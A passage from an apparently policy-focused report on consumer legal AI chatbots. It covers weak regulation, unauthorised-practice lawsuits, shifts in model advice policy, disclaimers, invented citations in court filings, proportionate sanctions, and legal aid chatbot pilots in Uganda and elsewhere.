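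Few binding rules require anything like this. The Legal Services Board found that there are almost no standards written for consumer legal AI, and that 58 percent of the standards that might apply are unenforceable guidance. These standards are weakest on identifying vulnerable users, directing people to other help, and giving them a way to complain. In the Board's survey and workshops, people in England and Wales wanted a minimum guarantee of accuracy, human oversight and redress for harm, among other protections. Legal Futures' *LSB exposes "expectation-reality gap" with legal AI* notes that these protections cost money, but AI help appeals to people largely because it's cheap.

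American states have binding rules against practising law without a licence, and Escher and colleagues want authorities to enforce them, along with consumer protection law. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT broke such a rule by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so it cannot practise law. Strict enforcement could prevent bad advice but would also take away the only help some people have. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers file more complaints under these rules than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries to consumers.

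A company's policy can change the advice people get much faster than a court can. In its published principles, Anthropic told its models in 2023 to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares the model to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. The share of replies that gave legal advice was 36 percentage points higher for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, than for Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. The models differ in other ways, so the new policy may not explain the whole change. In July 2026 Haiku was the default for free users and Fable was the best model for paying ones, so people who didn't pay were more likely to get general information instead of advice on their own case.

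Warnings are the easiest protection to provide. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) describes how the Czech non-profit Frank Bold let the public put legal questions to GPT-4 for five weeks in 2023 and told users not to trust the answers without verification, ideally by an experienced attorney. That advice is sensible in Prague but much less useful in a district with no lawyers. A warning can also protect the company more than the user. After a federal court held in 1999 that a program for writing wills amounted to practising law, Texas exempted software that carries a disclaimer.

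A more useful warning would tell the user what to check and where, for example that the deadline may have changed and that the court office can confirm it. Chatbots should also repeat the warning, since those in the American audit recommended a lawyer less often after the first reply. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers build citation checks into their free versions and have weak models decline high-stakes legal questions or pass them to stronger ones. Passing questions on would help most where free users get a weaker model and have nobody else to ask.

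### What courts and legal aid bodies owe

Courts can fairly require people to check citations only where checking is possible. It is possible in Canada, which has a free database of judgments, but not in much of the world. Courts that want to punish false citations should therefore first make their own decisions free to read.

Courts also need to tell people that AI can invent cases. Liu and colleagues found that instructions for self-represented litigants, such as a New Jersey guide from December 2024, didn't mention AI. They recommend that courts explain the problem and the possible penalties, offer simple tools for checking citations, and consider screening documents as they arrive. Screening would help opposing parties, who otherwise have to pay a lawyer to search for cases that don't exist.

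A penalty should depend on what the person could have known and can afford. A lawyer who files an invented case has neglected a professional duty and probably had access to a database. Someone who trusted a free chatbot may have had neither the training to doubt it nor any way to check. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits a sanction to what would deter others in a similar situation. A sum that a law firm would hardly notice can deter a person on a low income from going to court again. For a first mistake, a judge could strike out the false citation and let the person correct the document, so that a valid claim doesn't fail because of it.

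Judges and officials should meet at least the standard they set for the public. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot since April 2025 and received updated guidance on AI that October. Policy there treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no UK evaluation of whether that oversight works in practice. The Matjhabeng case suggests that anyone who decides another person's case should have opened every authority the decision cites.

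Legal aid bodies are well placed to test chatbots on local law because they know which questions people ask and have staff who can mark the answers. The Ugandan project will start with 100 to 150 users, expand to between 1,000 and 1,500, and grow to 10,000 only if WakiliBot meets its performance targets. Legal aid bodies also have to consider who controls a user's phone. Thomson Reuters describes Dada Wakili, a chatbot that gives information on inheritance, land and gender-based violence through WhatsApp and text messages, and notes that tools from the United States and Europe often assume a privacy that users elsewhere don't have. If a woman's partner reads her messages, even an accurate answer about her rights could endanger her.
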